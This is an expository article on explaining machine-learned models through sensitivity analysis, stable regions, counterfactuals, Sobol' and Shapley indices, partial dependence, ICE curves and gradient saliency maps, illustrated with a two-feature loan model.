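# Sensitivity analysis and stable regions as explanations of machine-learned models

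## Explaining a prediction by what changes it and what leaves it unchanged

A machine-learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in features, which are recorded facts about a person or thing, and outputs a number called the score. Often a threshold then turns the score into a class. For example, a bank may lend only to applicants who reach a certain score. The function can contain millions of fitted numbers, and even the bank would learn little about a single decision by reading them.

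An alternative is to treat the function as a closed box, changing an input and running the model again. The size of any change in the output shows how much that input matters. If the class stays the same, the test shows how different the applicant could have been without affecting the decision.

Engineers and environmental scientists have examined their simulations in this way for decades, and call it sensitivity analysis. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) define it as the study of how a model's inputs influence its output. They argue that the usual methods for interpreting machine-learned models are all forms of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers reinvented several of them without crediting the older field. This is a very broad use of the term. Methods are easier to tell apart if sensitivity means only how much the output changes when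 an input changes.

### A loan model with two features

Suppose a bank records two facts about each applicant, income and savings, and scales each of them to run from 0 to 1. Its model multiplies them:

score = income × savings

The bank approves a loan when the score is 0.25 or more. One applicant has an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the bank approves the loan. This applicant is the case, the single input whose prediction someone wants to explain.

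All possible applicants fill a square, with income along the bottom and savings up the side. The boundary between approval and refusal is the curve where the product of income and savings is exactly 0.25, or savings = 0.25 / income. It starts on the top edge at income 0.25 and savings 1, bends down through the point where both are 0.5, and ends on the right-hand edge at income 1 and savings 0.25. Approved applicants lie on or above the curve, in about 40% of the square. An applicant with an income below 0.25 is always refused, because savings cannot exceed 1.

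The boundary is curved because the two features interact, meaning that the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. An extra 0.1 of savings adds 0.1 to the score of someone with the highest income, but only 0.02 to the score of someone whose income is 0.2. At the bottom left corner, where income and savings are both 0, raising either one alone doesn't change the score, but raising both does. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) uses the same product of two features as a toy model and starts from that corner to show what an analyst misses by changing one feature at a time. If the bank had added income and savings instead of multiplying them, the boundary would be a straight line and an extra 0.1 of savings would add the same amount to everyone's score. Many explanation methods would then be hard to tell apart.

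### Four questions about one applicant

A person who wants the decision explained may be asking any of these:

- How strongly does the score respond to income, and how strongly to savings?
- How far could income and savings move before the bank changed its decision?
- What change would turn the approval into a refusal?
- How does the model treat applicants in general?

People often ask all of these questions with the single word "why", but they call for different methods. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted existing methods by the question each could help answer, then took the list to 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM. Their list separates "How to be that", the changes an input needs to get a different prediction, from "How to still be this", the changes it can undergo and keep the same prediction. They note that "How to be that"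 usually means the smallest such change, and "How to still be this" the largest. Questions about the whole model come under "How". The response of the score to one feature has no separate heading and falls partly under "Why" and partly under "What if". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a design procedure built on the same idea, in which a team finds out what its users are asking before it picks a technique.

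A sensitivity describes how the score responds to each feature, using one number per feature. It is easy to confuse with an attribution, which divides a single prediction among the features, usually by comparison with a reference input or an average. The two can disagree. If a bank's score were the sum of income and savings, it would be equally sensitive to both. But for an applicant with a large income and almost no savings, a comparison with someone who has neither would attribute nearly the whole score to income.

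A stable region shows how far the inputs can move. It is a set of inputs that contains the case and in which the class stays the same. If a model predicts a number instead of a class, the person asking has to choose how much the prediction can change and still count as "the same". Lemhadri and colleagues give the example of a prediction of 13 where the user regards anything from 10 to 20 as close enough. For the loan applicant, the largest stable region is everything on or above the curve. That answer is complete, but it only restates the model, and with thirty features nobody could draw it. Practical methods therefore look for a simpler shape inside the region. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses boxes, which allow each feature its own range.

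A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Everything else about the applicant stays the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. They add that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since it may involve something the person cannot alter, and that offering several counterfactuals may be better. The applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 already has the loan, so a counterfactual would serve as a warning of how much lower their savings would have had to be for the bank to refuse them.

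Its close relative is the semifactual explanation, which changes the input but keeps the prediction, as in "even if your savings had been lower, the bank would have approved your loan." Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, trace the idea through decades of debate about "even if" sentences in philosophy and psychology, and treat it as a special case of the counterfactual. A good counterfactual changes the outcome with a small change to the input, while a good semifactual keeps the outcome despite a large one, which is also why researchers have tested whether people accept semifactuals as reasons. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give the example of Mark, who has a middling credit score and a loan of $20,000. The bank would still have approved a loan of $65,000 (the semifactual) but would have rejected one of $70,000 (a counterfactual), so the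 decision boundary lies between those amounts.

A semifactual is one point of a stable region, and a handful of them does not show that the whole region is stable. If the loan applicant's income had been 0.55 instead of 0.8, the score would have been 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, still an approval. If only savings had changed, from 0.5 to 0.35, the score would have been 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, also an approval. Both semifactuals are true, but if the two changes are combined, the score is 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.1925 and the bank refuses the loan. A claim that a whole region is stable has to cover such combinations, so it is much stronger than any list of single changes, and harder to check.

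Aryal and Keane seem to have shifted on a related point. In their 2023 survey, they require a semifactual to hold with other things equal, and not to depend on subtle interactions with other features. By 2026 they think that an "even if" sentence leads the listener to wonder which other feature is keeping the outcome the same. The later view looks right for the loan model, since this applicant's savings can fall substantially without changing the outcome, but only because the income is high.

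Answering the question about applicants in general requires a summary explanation, which reduces the model's behaviour over many inputs to a few numbers, curves or rules. Examples include a ranking of the features and a graph of the average score against income. Such a summary may not fit any particular applicant. For example, an average over the whole square mixes people for whom extra savings count heavily with people for whom they hardly count.

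### Gradient, distance, local and global

Three pieces of vocabulary recur in nearly all of these methods.

If we change one feature of a case by a tiny amount, hold the others fixed, and divide the change in the score by the change in the feature, we get the slope for that feature. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each feature, and it gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. It describes the score only near the case. When the score is curved, the gradient becomes a poorer guide farther away, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal a short distance from the case. The gradient is taken of the score because the predicted class, such as "approved", is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary, so its slope carries no information.

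Distance measures a change in several features with a single number. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a change of 0.3 in income and 0.4 in savings has size 0.5. The other common measure uses only the largest single change, here 0.4. With two features, the inputs within a given Euclidean distance of a case form a disc, and those within a given largest change form a square. The choice of measure makes little difference with two features but a large one in a picture of 10,000 pixels, where changing every pixel by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 by the largest single change and 10 by Euclidean distance.

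Both measures depend on the units. There is no natural way to compare a pound of income with a year of age, so somebody has to choose one. The loan model scales both features to the same range, while Lemhadri and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely its values spread. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open. They point out that philosophers have long debated how to measure the distance between possible worlds without reaching agreement, and that the sensible choice may depend on what the person concerned can change. Which refusal counts as "the nearest" therefore depends partly on the model and partly on how somebody chose to measure distance.

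Local sensitivity analysis, as Scholbeck and colleagues describe it, looks at one location among the inputs. Global analysis varies all the inputs at once and treats them as random draws from a probability distribution. It therefore depends on how common each kind of applicant is, which the model does not contain. Two banks could use the identical formula and get different global sensitivities because their customers differ. There is also no single agreed definition of global sensitivity, whereas the slope is a fairly obvious measure at a single point. People often want both views. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) presents SAInT, a program that combines them in one interface so that experts without programming skills can investigate problem cases and see which features matter across the whole dataset. A stable region does not fit neatly into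 either category. It is local because it belongs to one case, but it can cover much of the square.

### The model and the world

All of these methods run or inspect the model, so they describe the model. The loan formula determines what the bank will do with an application, but not whether people with savings repay their debts. Wachter and colleagues compare a model to a person with beliefs. A counterfactual describes what the person would believe under other circumstances, and those beliefs "need not reflect reality". For example, if someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, it is true that they would not have trusted the stranger if he or she had been born in another month, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy.

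Some purposes call for an explanation of the model rather than of the world. An applicant refused by a bank needs to know about the bank's model, whether or not the model is right, because it produced the refusal. Lemhadri and colleagues therefore set out to explain predictions "without regard to the unknowable data-generating process", the real-world mechanism that produced the data.

Such an explanation can mislead someone who reads it as advice about the world. In the standard example, retold in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could decide whom to admit. One model consisted of readable rules, which linked a history of asthma to low risk. This matched the data, because patients with asthma typically went straight to intensive care and the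 treatment worked. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers deployed a simpler and more transparent model instead.

Transparency lets people notice such a pattern but does not remove it from the data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed 1989 hospital records of pneumonia patients and found that the odds of death were about 20% lower with a history of asthma and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. The effect did not depend on the type of model they used. A sensitivity analysis of any of these models would correctly show that adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk.

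Researchers often make this mistake. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for explaining single predictions. About 42.5% of the studies treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. To see how far this could be justified, Wang and colleagues generated artificial data from known formulas, trained models on them, and checked whether the tools recovered the true direction and ranking of the features. The results often looked reasonable on average but could be badly wrong for individual instances, even when the model predicted well. The main cause was correlation between features. Equally accurate models could also yield quite different explanations. Wang and colleagues recommend using such explanations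 to propose hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses by other means. Scholbeck and colleagues add that even a model that predicts perfectly cannot show which way causation runs, and that settling this requires assumptions from outside the model.

Correlated features also make it harder to decide which inputs to test. If hardly anyone with a very high income has no savings, the bank's data contain almost no such people, and the model's score for them is an extrapolation. Dandl and colleagues still test their boxes on such artificial inputs, because they want the boxes to be faithful to the model. Scholbeck and colleagues partly agree, since the extrapolated score is the model's actual output, but they question how useful an explanation is where the model reflects nothing real. That probably depends on who is using it. A bank checking its model for faults should want to know how the model scores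 unusual combinations of income and savings, while an applicant gains little from hearing that the loan would still be approved for a combination no customer has ever had.

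## From 1973: measuring which inputs matter across a whole model

Global sensitivity analysis grew out of simulation. A program that simulates a chemical reaction or a river basin needs dozens of numbers as inputs, and scientists know many of them only roughly. They want to find out which of these uncertain inputs affect the result most, so they know which to measure more carefully. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, note that guidelines in Europe and the United States prescribe such an analysis for models used in regulation.

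A machine-learned model poses much the same problem, since it is easy to run but practically impossible to understand by reading it. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi and colleagues, 2021) counts models fitted to data as subjects of the field, alongside simulations built from equations. But the people who developed the methods mostly had simulations in mind, and one run of a simulation can take hours, so much of their literature is about how to use fewer runs.

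### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to start from a base point, change one input, record how the output changes, then reset that input and move on to the next. This takes little computation, and it is always clear which input caused a change. Most modellers use this method. Saltelli and colleagues report that only 4 in every 100 modelling papers with a sensitivity analysis in 2014 used a global method.

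The modeller never tries two changes together, so the method fails at the corner of the loan model where both features are 0. A base point in the middle of the square is better but still misleading. With income and savings both at 0.5, the score is 0.25, and moving either feature across its whole range takes the score from 0 to 0.5. An analyst who added up these separate effects would expect an applicant with the maximum of both to score 0.75, but the model gives 1. About 15% of the square has a score above 0.5, and none of the analyst's single changes reach it. The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* describe a capture-the-flag game in which speed and stealth work in combination, so changing one at a time makes both seem unimportant.

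The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof that the method is inefficient. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and the base point is in the middle, all the tested points lie within 0.5 of it, inside a ball that just touches the sides of the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of the square. With three it fills 52% of the cube, and with ten only 0.25%. Saltelli (2016) calls the remaining 99.75% unexplored and compares the analyst to someone totally blind. That is a little unfair, because any practical sample leaves most of a ten-dimensional cube empty, and changing one input at a time is enough if the inputs don't interact. But the analyst can't know whether they interact without trying some combinations.

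Trying every combination of input values is rarely possible. With just a high and a low value for each input, three inputs need 8 runs and thirty need more than a billion.

### Oscillating inputs and random starting points

In 1973, chemists studying networks of coupled reactions published the Fourier Amplitude Sensitivity Test (FAST), which varies all of a model's inputs in a single series of runs. Each input oscillates across its range at its own frequency, which makes the output oscillate too. Fourier analysis then splits the output into its component frequencies to show how much of the variation each input causes.

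Suppose income completes 11 cycles during the series and savings complete 21. Movement in the score at 11 cycles or its multiples then comes from income, and movement at 21 or its multiples comes from savings. Multiplying two oscillations also creates new ones at the sum and difference of their frequencies, so the interaction between income and savings appears at 32 and 10 cycles. The input frequencies have to be chosen so that these sets of frequencies don't overlap. *Fourier-based methods*, a guide from CEA, the French atomic energy agency, explains that this method replaces an average over many dimensions with an average along one curve, and that the same runs can be used for every input. In its usual form FAST estimates only the separate effect of each input, although later versions include interactions.

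Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, took a different route. He kept the single changes, which are easy to interpret, but made them from many random starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect:

elementary effect of input j = (output after raising input j by Δ − output before) / Δ

The step Δ is the same throughout. A path that changes each of k inputs once takes k + 1 model runs, so N paths take N(k + 1). With 30 inputs and 10 paths, that is 310 runs.

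The analyst then computes the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. A large mean indicates that the input matters overall. A large standard deviation indicates that its effect depends on the starting point, because the input interacts with others or because the output is curved in that input. In the loan model, raising income by Δ adds Δ × savings to the score, so the elementary effect of income equals the applicant's savings. If savings are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The score is linear in income, so all of that spread comes from the interaction with savings.

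An important input can have a mean effect of zero if it raises the output in some places and lowers it in others, because the effects cancel. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, describe the usual fix, by Campolongo and colleagues, which is to average the absolute values of the effects.

### Dividing up the variance

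The most influential approach came from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a theorem that splits a function into a constant, a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on. An English version followed in 1993. For the loan model the split is:

income × savings = 1/4 + ½(income − ½) + ½(savings − ½) + (income − ½)(savings − ½)

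The constant 1/4 is the average score. Each of the other terms averages to zero over any feature it contains, which makes the split unique. If the features are independent, this condition also makes the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the score. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely the scores spread.) When income and savings are independent and uniform, the variance of the score is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. The income term accounts for 3/144, the savings term for 3/144 and the interaction for 1/144.

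Dividing a term's variance by the total gives its Sobol' index. For an output Y and an input X_j, the first-order index is

S_j = Var( E[Y | X_j] ) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X_j] is the average output at a given value of X_j. Saltelli and colleagues put it in plain English as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone could fix that input. For both income and savings it is 3/7, or about 43%. The interaction index is 1/7.

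A model with ten inputs has 1,023 such terms, far too many to report. In 1996 Homma and Saltelli introduced the total index, which collects every term that involves a given input:

T_j = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except X_j) ] / Var(Y)

The total index of X_j is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were known. For each loan feature it is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The two totals add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. If an input's first-order and total indices are equal, it doesn't interact with any other input.

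Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, warns against ranking inputs by their first-order indices when these add up to much less than 1. If two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements, both indices can be tiny while the interaction is large, a sign that compounds of the two elements matter. He also shows that fixing an input at some value causes an average squared error, as a share of the variance, that is at least as large as the input's total index and has a better than even chance of being less than three times as large. Fixing savings at 0.5 in the loan model gives an error of exactly 4/7, which is too large to justify removing savings. Dropping the interaction term and keeping both features gives an error of only 1/7.

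Sobol' thought the indices were fairly obvious and considered his real breakthrough to be an algorithm that estimates them from runs of the model alone. The loan example shows why it works. One estimate uses pairs of applicants who have the same income but unrelated savings. If income matters by itself, their scores will tend to be high or low together. The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they move together, is 1/48, or 3/144, and equals the variance of the income term. The other estimate uses pairs with the same savings but unrelated incomes. Half the average squared difference between their scores is 1/36, or 4/144, which is the variance used to calculate income's total index.

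Estimating both indices for k inputs in this way takes about N(k + 2) runs, where N is often in the thousands. With 30 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 32,000 runs, which would take more than three and a half years at an hour each. Simulation modellers therefore often fit a fast approximation, called an emulator, and analyse that instead. A loan model can score 32,000 applicants in seconds, so computing time is much less of an obstacle in machine learning, at least for small models.

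The indices depend strongly on the range of the inputs and on which output we analyse. If all of a bank's customers had savings between 0.4 and 0.6, income alone would account for about 95% of the variance, even with the same formula. The figures above are for the score. If we instead analyse the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, each first-order index falls to about 34% and the interaction rises from 14% to 32%. The interaction rises because the threshold makes the effect of each feature depend more on the other. For example, an applicant with a low income is refused whatever their savings.

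### Slopes and Shapley effects

Slopes offer a cheaper substitute. Sobol' and Kucherenko studied the average of the squared slope over all inputs, written ν, and proved an upper bound on the total index:

T_j ≤ ν_j / (π² × Var(Y))

For income in the loan model, ν is the average of savings squared, or 1/3, and the bound is 0.69, compared with a true value of 0.57. Replacing π² with 12 gives the true value exactly, 4/7. Sobol later proved that, with this replacement, the two measures agree whenever the output changes linearly with the input.

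A small ν therefore means that an input is safe to ignore, but a large ν is harder to interpret. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four inputs in which the first two each have a total index of 0.289 and the other two each have 0.237. The second input has a ν of 3.26, larger than the other three values of ν combined, because the output is very steep in that input near the ends of its range. A short steep stretch raises the average squared slope a lot but the variance very little. These measures are therefore useful for first discarding the inputs that hardly matter, so that the method that takes more computation is needed only for the rest.

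Sobol' indices leave open who should get credit for an interaction. First-order indices give it to nobody and total indices give it to everybody involved. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed settling this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley had devised for dividing the earnings of a group of players. Add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much additional variance each one explains as it arrives. The average over all the orders is what researchers now call the input's Shapley effect. In the loan model, income explains 3/7 of the variance if it comes first and 4/7 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 1/2. Savings get the other half. (The same rule can divide a single prediction among features, as the next section describes.)

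Shapley effects are mostly a convenience when inputs are independent, but they matter more when inputs are dependent. Suppose every applicant's savings equalled their income. Either feature would then reveal the score exactly, so both first-order indices would be 1. Both total indices would be 0, because nothing remains uncertain about one feature once the other is known. On the usual interpretation, each feature would explain all the variation in the score, yet neither would be needed. The Shapley effects would each be 1/2, but they would also be 1/2 if the bank's formula used income alone, because savings would still reveal income. Shapley effects can therefore show which facts predict the score, but not which facts the formula uses.

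### The same quantities under new names

Researchers began applying sensitivity analysis to neural networks in the 1990s, often by computing the slope of the output with respect to each input and averaging it over the data. This takes little computation because training a network already involves computing slopes. Scholbeck and colleagues observe that people still associate "sensitivity analysis" with neural networks much more than with other kinds of machine-learned model.

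The methods that became standard for all kinds of model appeared in 2001 with their own names. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance along with random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Permutation importance is calculated by measuring the model's error on a set of cases, shuffling one feature's values among those cases, and measuring the error again. The increase in error is that feature's importance.

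If the loan model's score predicts some real outcome perfectly, its error starts at zero. Shuffling income gives each applicant someone else's income but leaves their savings unchanged. The average squared error rises to 1/18, twice the 1/36 used to calculate the total index, because both calculations compare applicants who have the same savings but different incomes. In this ideal case, permutation importance with squared error is a rescaled total Sobol' index. The two measures can differ when the model makes mistakes, as real models do. If a model relies heavily on a feature that is pure noise, that feature has a large total index, but shuffling it on fresh data may not make the predictions any worse.

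Jerome Friedman's partial dependence, from the same year, produces a curve. Its height at an income of 0.3 is the average score when everyone's income is set to 0.3 and their savings are left unchanged. Across all incomes, the curve is the straight line income / 2. This line is the sum of the constant and the income term in Sobol's decomposition, and its variance is the numerator of income's first-order index.

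Scholbeck and colleagues base their position on such coincidences. They trace the decomposition to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding and point out that machine-learning researchers know it as functional ANOVA. They also describe machine learning as a chain of functions. One chooses the training settings, the next turns data and settings into a model, and another turns the model into an explanation. A method for studying inputs and outputs can be applied to any of these functions. Researchers have used both partial dependence and functional ANOVA to find out which training settings affect a model's accuracy.

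Scholbeck and colleagues object that machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's importance, so scores from different methods often can't be compared. Sensitivity analysts normally state their purpose first, such as finding the input most worth measuring or the inputs that can safely be fixed, and choose an index to suit it. They also screen inputs with a method that needs little computation, such as Morris's, before computing Sobol' indices, which need much more. These habits seem worth copying whether or not one accepts the paper's general claim that interpreting a machine-learned model is a form of sensitivity analysis. That claim is convincing for partial dependence and permutation importance, whose formulas nearly match ones used in sensitivity analysis. It is less convincing for counterfactual explanations, which the paper also includes, because a counterfactual is an input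 and not a measure of influence.

Sobol' indices have also worked for images. Fel and colleagues used them in 2021 to find the regions of a picture that matter to a classifier, an application that Scholbeck and colleagues list. The method divides the picture into a grid and obscures each cell by a random amount. These amounts are the inputs, and the classifier's score for the class is the output. A cell's total index includes effects that depend on other cells, as when a classifier recognises a face if either eye is visible. Computing total indices for an 8 by 8 grid with N = 32 takes 32 × 65 = 2,080 runs of the classifier. This applies a global method locally, because only the obscuring varies and the picture stays the same.

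### When the average hides opposite effects

Partial dependence has the same weakness as Morris's mean. An example by Goldstein and colleagues, who introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in 2015, shows how bad it can get. Three inputs, a, b and c, vary independently between −1 and 1, and the output is

0.2a − 5b + 10b if c is above 0, and 0.2a − 5b otherwise

When c is above 0, raising b by 1 raises the output by 5. Otherwise it lowers the output by 5. These effects cancel out on average, so the partial dependence curve for b is flat, and a reader would conclude that b has no effect.

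An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies. There is one curve per case, and partial dependence is the average of them all. For b the plot is a cross, with half the lines rising and half falling. In the loan model, each applicant's curve for income is a straight line whose slope is their savings, so the lines fan out from zero. The applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 has average savings, so their income curve coincides with the partial dependence line. Their savings curve has a slope of 0.8, against an average of 0.5. It drops below the bank's threshold of 0.25 when savings fall below 0.3125, while the average curve does so when savings fall below 0.5. ICE curves can also help to bound a stable region, as a later section explains.

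Hundreds of curves for each of dozens of features are more than anyone wants to look at. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, therefore reduce them to numbers. They take the standard deviation of each curve, which measures how much the prediction moves along it, and average this over all the curves. The standard deviation of those values shows how much the feature's influence differs from case to case. They tried the measures on Goldstein's function, with these results:

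| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Importance from partial dependence | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average importance from ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Spread of importance between ICE curves | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

Partial dependence ranks input *a* first, although *a* hardly matters. The ICE average and the total Sobol' index both correct this, and the Sobol' index takes less computation. But the ICE average is in the same units as the output, comes from curves that people can inspect, and distinguishes *b* from *c*, which have nearly the same total index.

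The new numbers can miss interactions. The spread for b is 0, although b is part of the strongest interaction in the model, because its curves are equally steep and differ only in direction. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this and advise looking at the plots. They also treat equality between the ICE average and the partial dependence importance as a sign that there is no interaction, but the loan model is a counterexample. Both values are 0.144 for income because all the curves slope upwards and nothing cancels, yet the interaction makes up a seventh of the variance. Their third measure, the correlation between each curve and the average curve, does not detect it either, because straight lines rising at different rates correlate perfectly. Only the spread, at 0.083, reveals it. Comparing the two averages detects interactions that change a curve's shape or direction, but can overlook those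 that change only its scale.

Palar and colleagues prove that, for certain classes of function, the ICE average is never smaller than the partial dependence importance. This seems to hold for functions in general when the inputs are independent, because the average of a set of curves can't vary more than the curves do on average.

An ICE curve still changes only one feature at a time. In *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods*, Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues (2026) address this with MUCE, a method that searches for the feature combinations that matter around a single case. MUCE moves one feature in small steps. At each step, it also tries small changes to the other features, keeps the ones that give the highest and lowest predictions, and continues from there. This produces an upper and a lower curve instead of a single line.

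Two scores summarise the plots within a chosen range, which in the experiments was 5% of a numerical feature's range in either direction. "Stability" is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest predictions on the ICE curve. "Uncertainty" is the average gap between the two MUCE curves. If only income changes by up to 0.05, the loan applicant's score stays between 0.375 and 0.425, so stability is 0.95. If only savings change by that much, the score stays between 0.36 and 0.44, so stability is 0.92. If both change, the score can fall to 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.3375, which is still an approval.

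In one of their artificial datasets, a case near a corner of the boundary has stability scores of 1.00 and 0.84 for its two features, and changing either feature alone does not change the predicted class. But raising one by 0.22 and lowering the other by 0.19 makes the predicted probability drop sharply. The first section described the same situation, where two changes that are harmless on their own lead to a refusal when combined.

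Their housing example is harder to interpret. The average number of bedrooms has perfect stability but an uncertainty of 0.87, and most other features have nearly the same uncertainty. This is probably because the search could use all five income categories, so its "neighbourhood" included very different districts. When income itself was the feature under study, the uncertainty fell to 0.23. The search is also greedy, taking the best available step each time, so it can get stuck. Ruiz-España and colleagues show a case where the curve meant to follow the highest prediction falls below the plain ICE curve. MUCE can therefore miss a dangerous combination, although any it finds is real.

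### Inputs that no real case has

Permutation importance, partial dependence and ICE curves all combine one person's value for a feature with another person's values for the rest. When features are correlated, many of these combinations don't occur in real people. Shuffling height in a medical dataset, for example, produces records of adults who are 190 centimetres tall and weigh 45 kilograms.

Suppose again that everyone's savings equal their income in the loan model. Partial dependence still gives the line income / 2, so its height is 0.5 at an income of 1. But every real applicant with an income of 1 has savings of 1 and a score of 1. The curve is lower because it averages over combinations that no applicant has, such as a high income with no savings.

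One could instead average only over applicants who actually have a given income. This gives the curve income², which passes through 1 as it should. But it attributes to income the effect of the savings that come with it, so the curve would rise even if the formula didn't use income.

Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu published in 2020, avoid both problems. The method cuts the range of income into short intervals. For each applicant in an interval, it computes the score at the interval's upper and lower ends, with savings unchanged, and takes the difference. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up these averages from left to right. Applicants only ever move a short distance from their real position, and because each is compared with themselves, the savings that come with a higher income don't enter into it. As a formula, before a constant is subtracted to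 centre the curve:

effect at income z = ∫₀ᶻ E[ slope of the score for income | income = t ] dt

In the loan model, the slope for income is savings, which here equal t, so the effect of income is z²/2. The effect of savings is also z²/2, and the two add up to z², the score real applicants get. When the features are independent, the method gives the same curve as partial dependence, apart from the constant.

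Opposite effects can still cancel when the slopes are averaged. For Goldstein's function, the average slope for b is zero everywhere, so the accumulated curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. The interval width is also a compromise, since wide intervals bring back unrealistic inputs and narrow ones contain few cases and give a jagged curve.

There are similar repairs for the other methods. An analyst can shuffle income only among applicants with similar savings. This keeps the combinations plausible but measures only what income adds beyond savings, which is nothing if the two always go together. Retraining the model without income avoids artificial inputs, but the result is then about a different model. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest computing slopes or elementary effects only where the training data are dense. It may also be best to measure income and savings as a group. Sobol's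 1990 algorithm already worked for arbitrary groups of inputs, while Scholbeck and colleagues note that grouping has only recently become a topic in machine learning.

When features are correlated, the terms of a variance decomposition are correlated too, so their variances don't add up to the total without the covariances between them. The decomposition may also not be unique. Shapley effects still give shares of the variance that add up to 1, but a feature the model doesn't use can receive a nonzero share.

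Some analysts see no need for repairs, because they want to know what the formula does with any possible input. This is often reasonable for simulations. An engineer designing a wing can choose its dimensions separately, so Palar and colleagues assume independent inputs. They make the same assumption about an offshore wind turbine, where the inputs include wind speed, wind direction and wave height. In their results, wind speed matters most for the bending of the tower, and the strongest interaction is between wave height and wind direction. But strong winds tend to raise high waves, so some of the input combinations behind those results, such as a gale over a flat sea, would seldom occur at a real turbine.

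## From 2010: gradients and attributions for single predictions

The neural-network researchers of the 1990s averaged slopes over many cases. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) instead uses the gradient at a single case to show which features influenced that prediction. Many later methods either build on the gradient or try to correct its faults.

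### The gradient as an explanation

A positive slope in such an explanation means raising the feature slightly makes the class more likely. For classifiers that output only a class and no score, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth model to the classifier's predictions and used that model's slopes.

In the loan model, the slope for income equals the applicant's savings, and the slope for savings equals their income. The gradient for the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.5 is therefore 0.5 for income and 0.8 for savings. A small rise in savings increases the model's output for this applicant more than an equal rise in income. For an applicant with income 0.5 and savings 0.8, the rise in income has the larger effect.

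The paper's most demanding test comes from drug discovery. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, then computed the gradient for 4,512 others. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these tend to make a compound mutagenic and that five others counteract them. When the researchers ranked all 142 by average slope, nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones came at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The other harmful substructure ranked 81st and occurred in very few compounds.

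An average was enough to show that result, but the finding about steroids required looking at individual compounds. Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, raised the predicted probability for almost all the other compounds that contained them, but in steroids their slopes were just below zero. Chemists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides, and the classifier had not been given this information. Comparing the gradients with the chemists' finding tests the model and the explanation together. They agreed partly because the model had learned the right chemistry. If it had been wrong about epoxides, an accurate gradient would have disagreed with the chemists.

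### Slopes drawn as a picture

When the input is a photograph, every pixel is a feature, so the list of slopes is too long to read. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed the slopes as an image, now usually called a saliency map. They computed the slope of one class's score for every pixel and ignored the sign. A colour picture has three slopes at each pixel, one per colour channel, and they kept the largest. Bright spots show where a small change would affect the score most. All the slopes come from a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, so a map takes very little time to compute.

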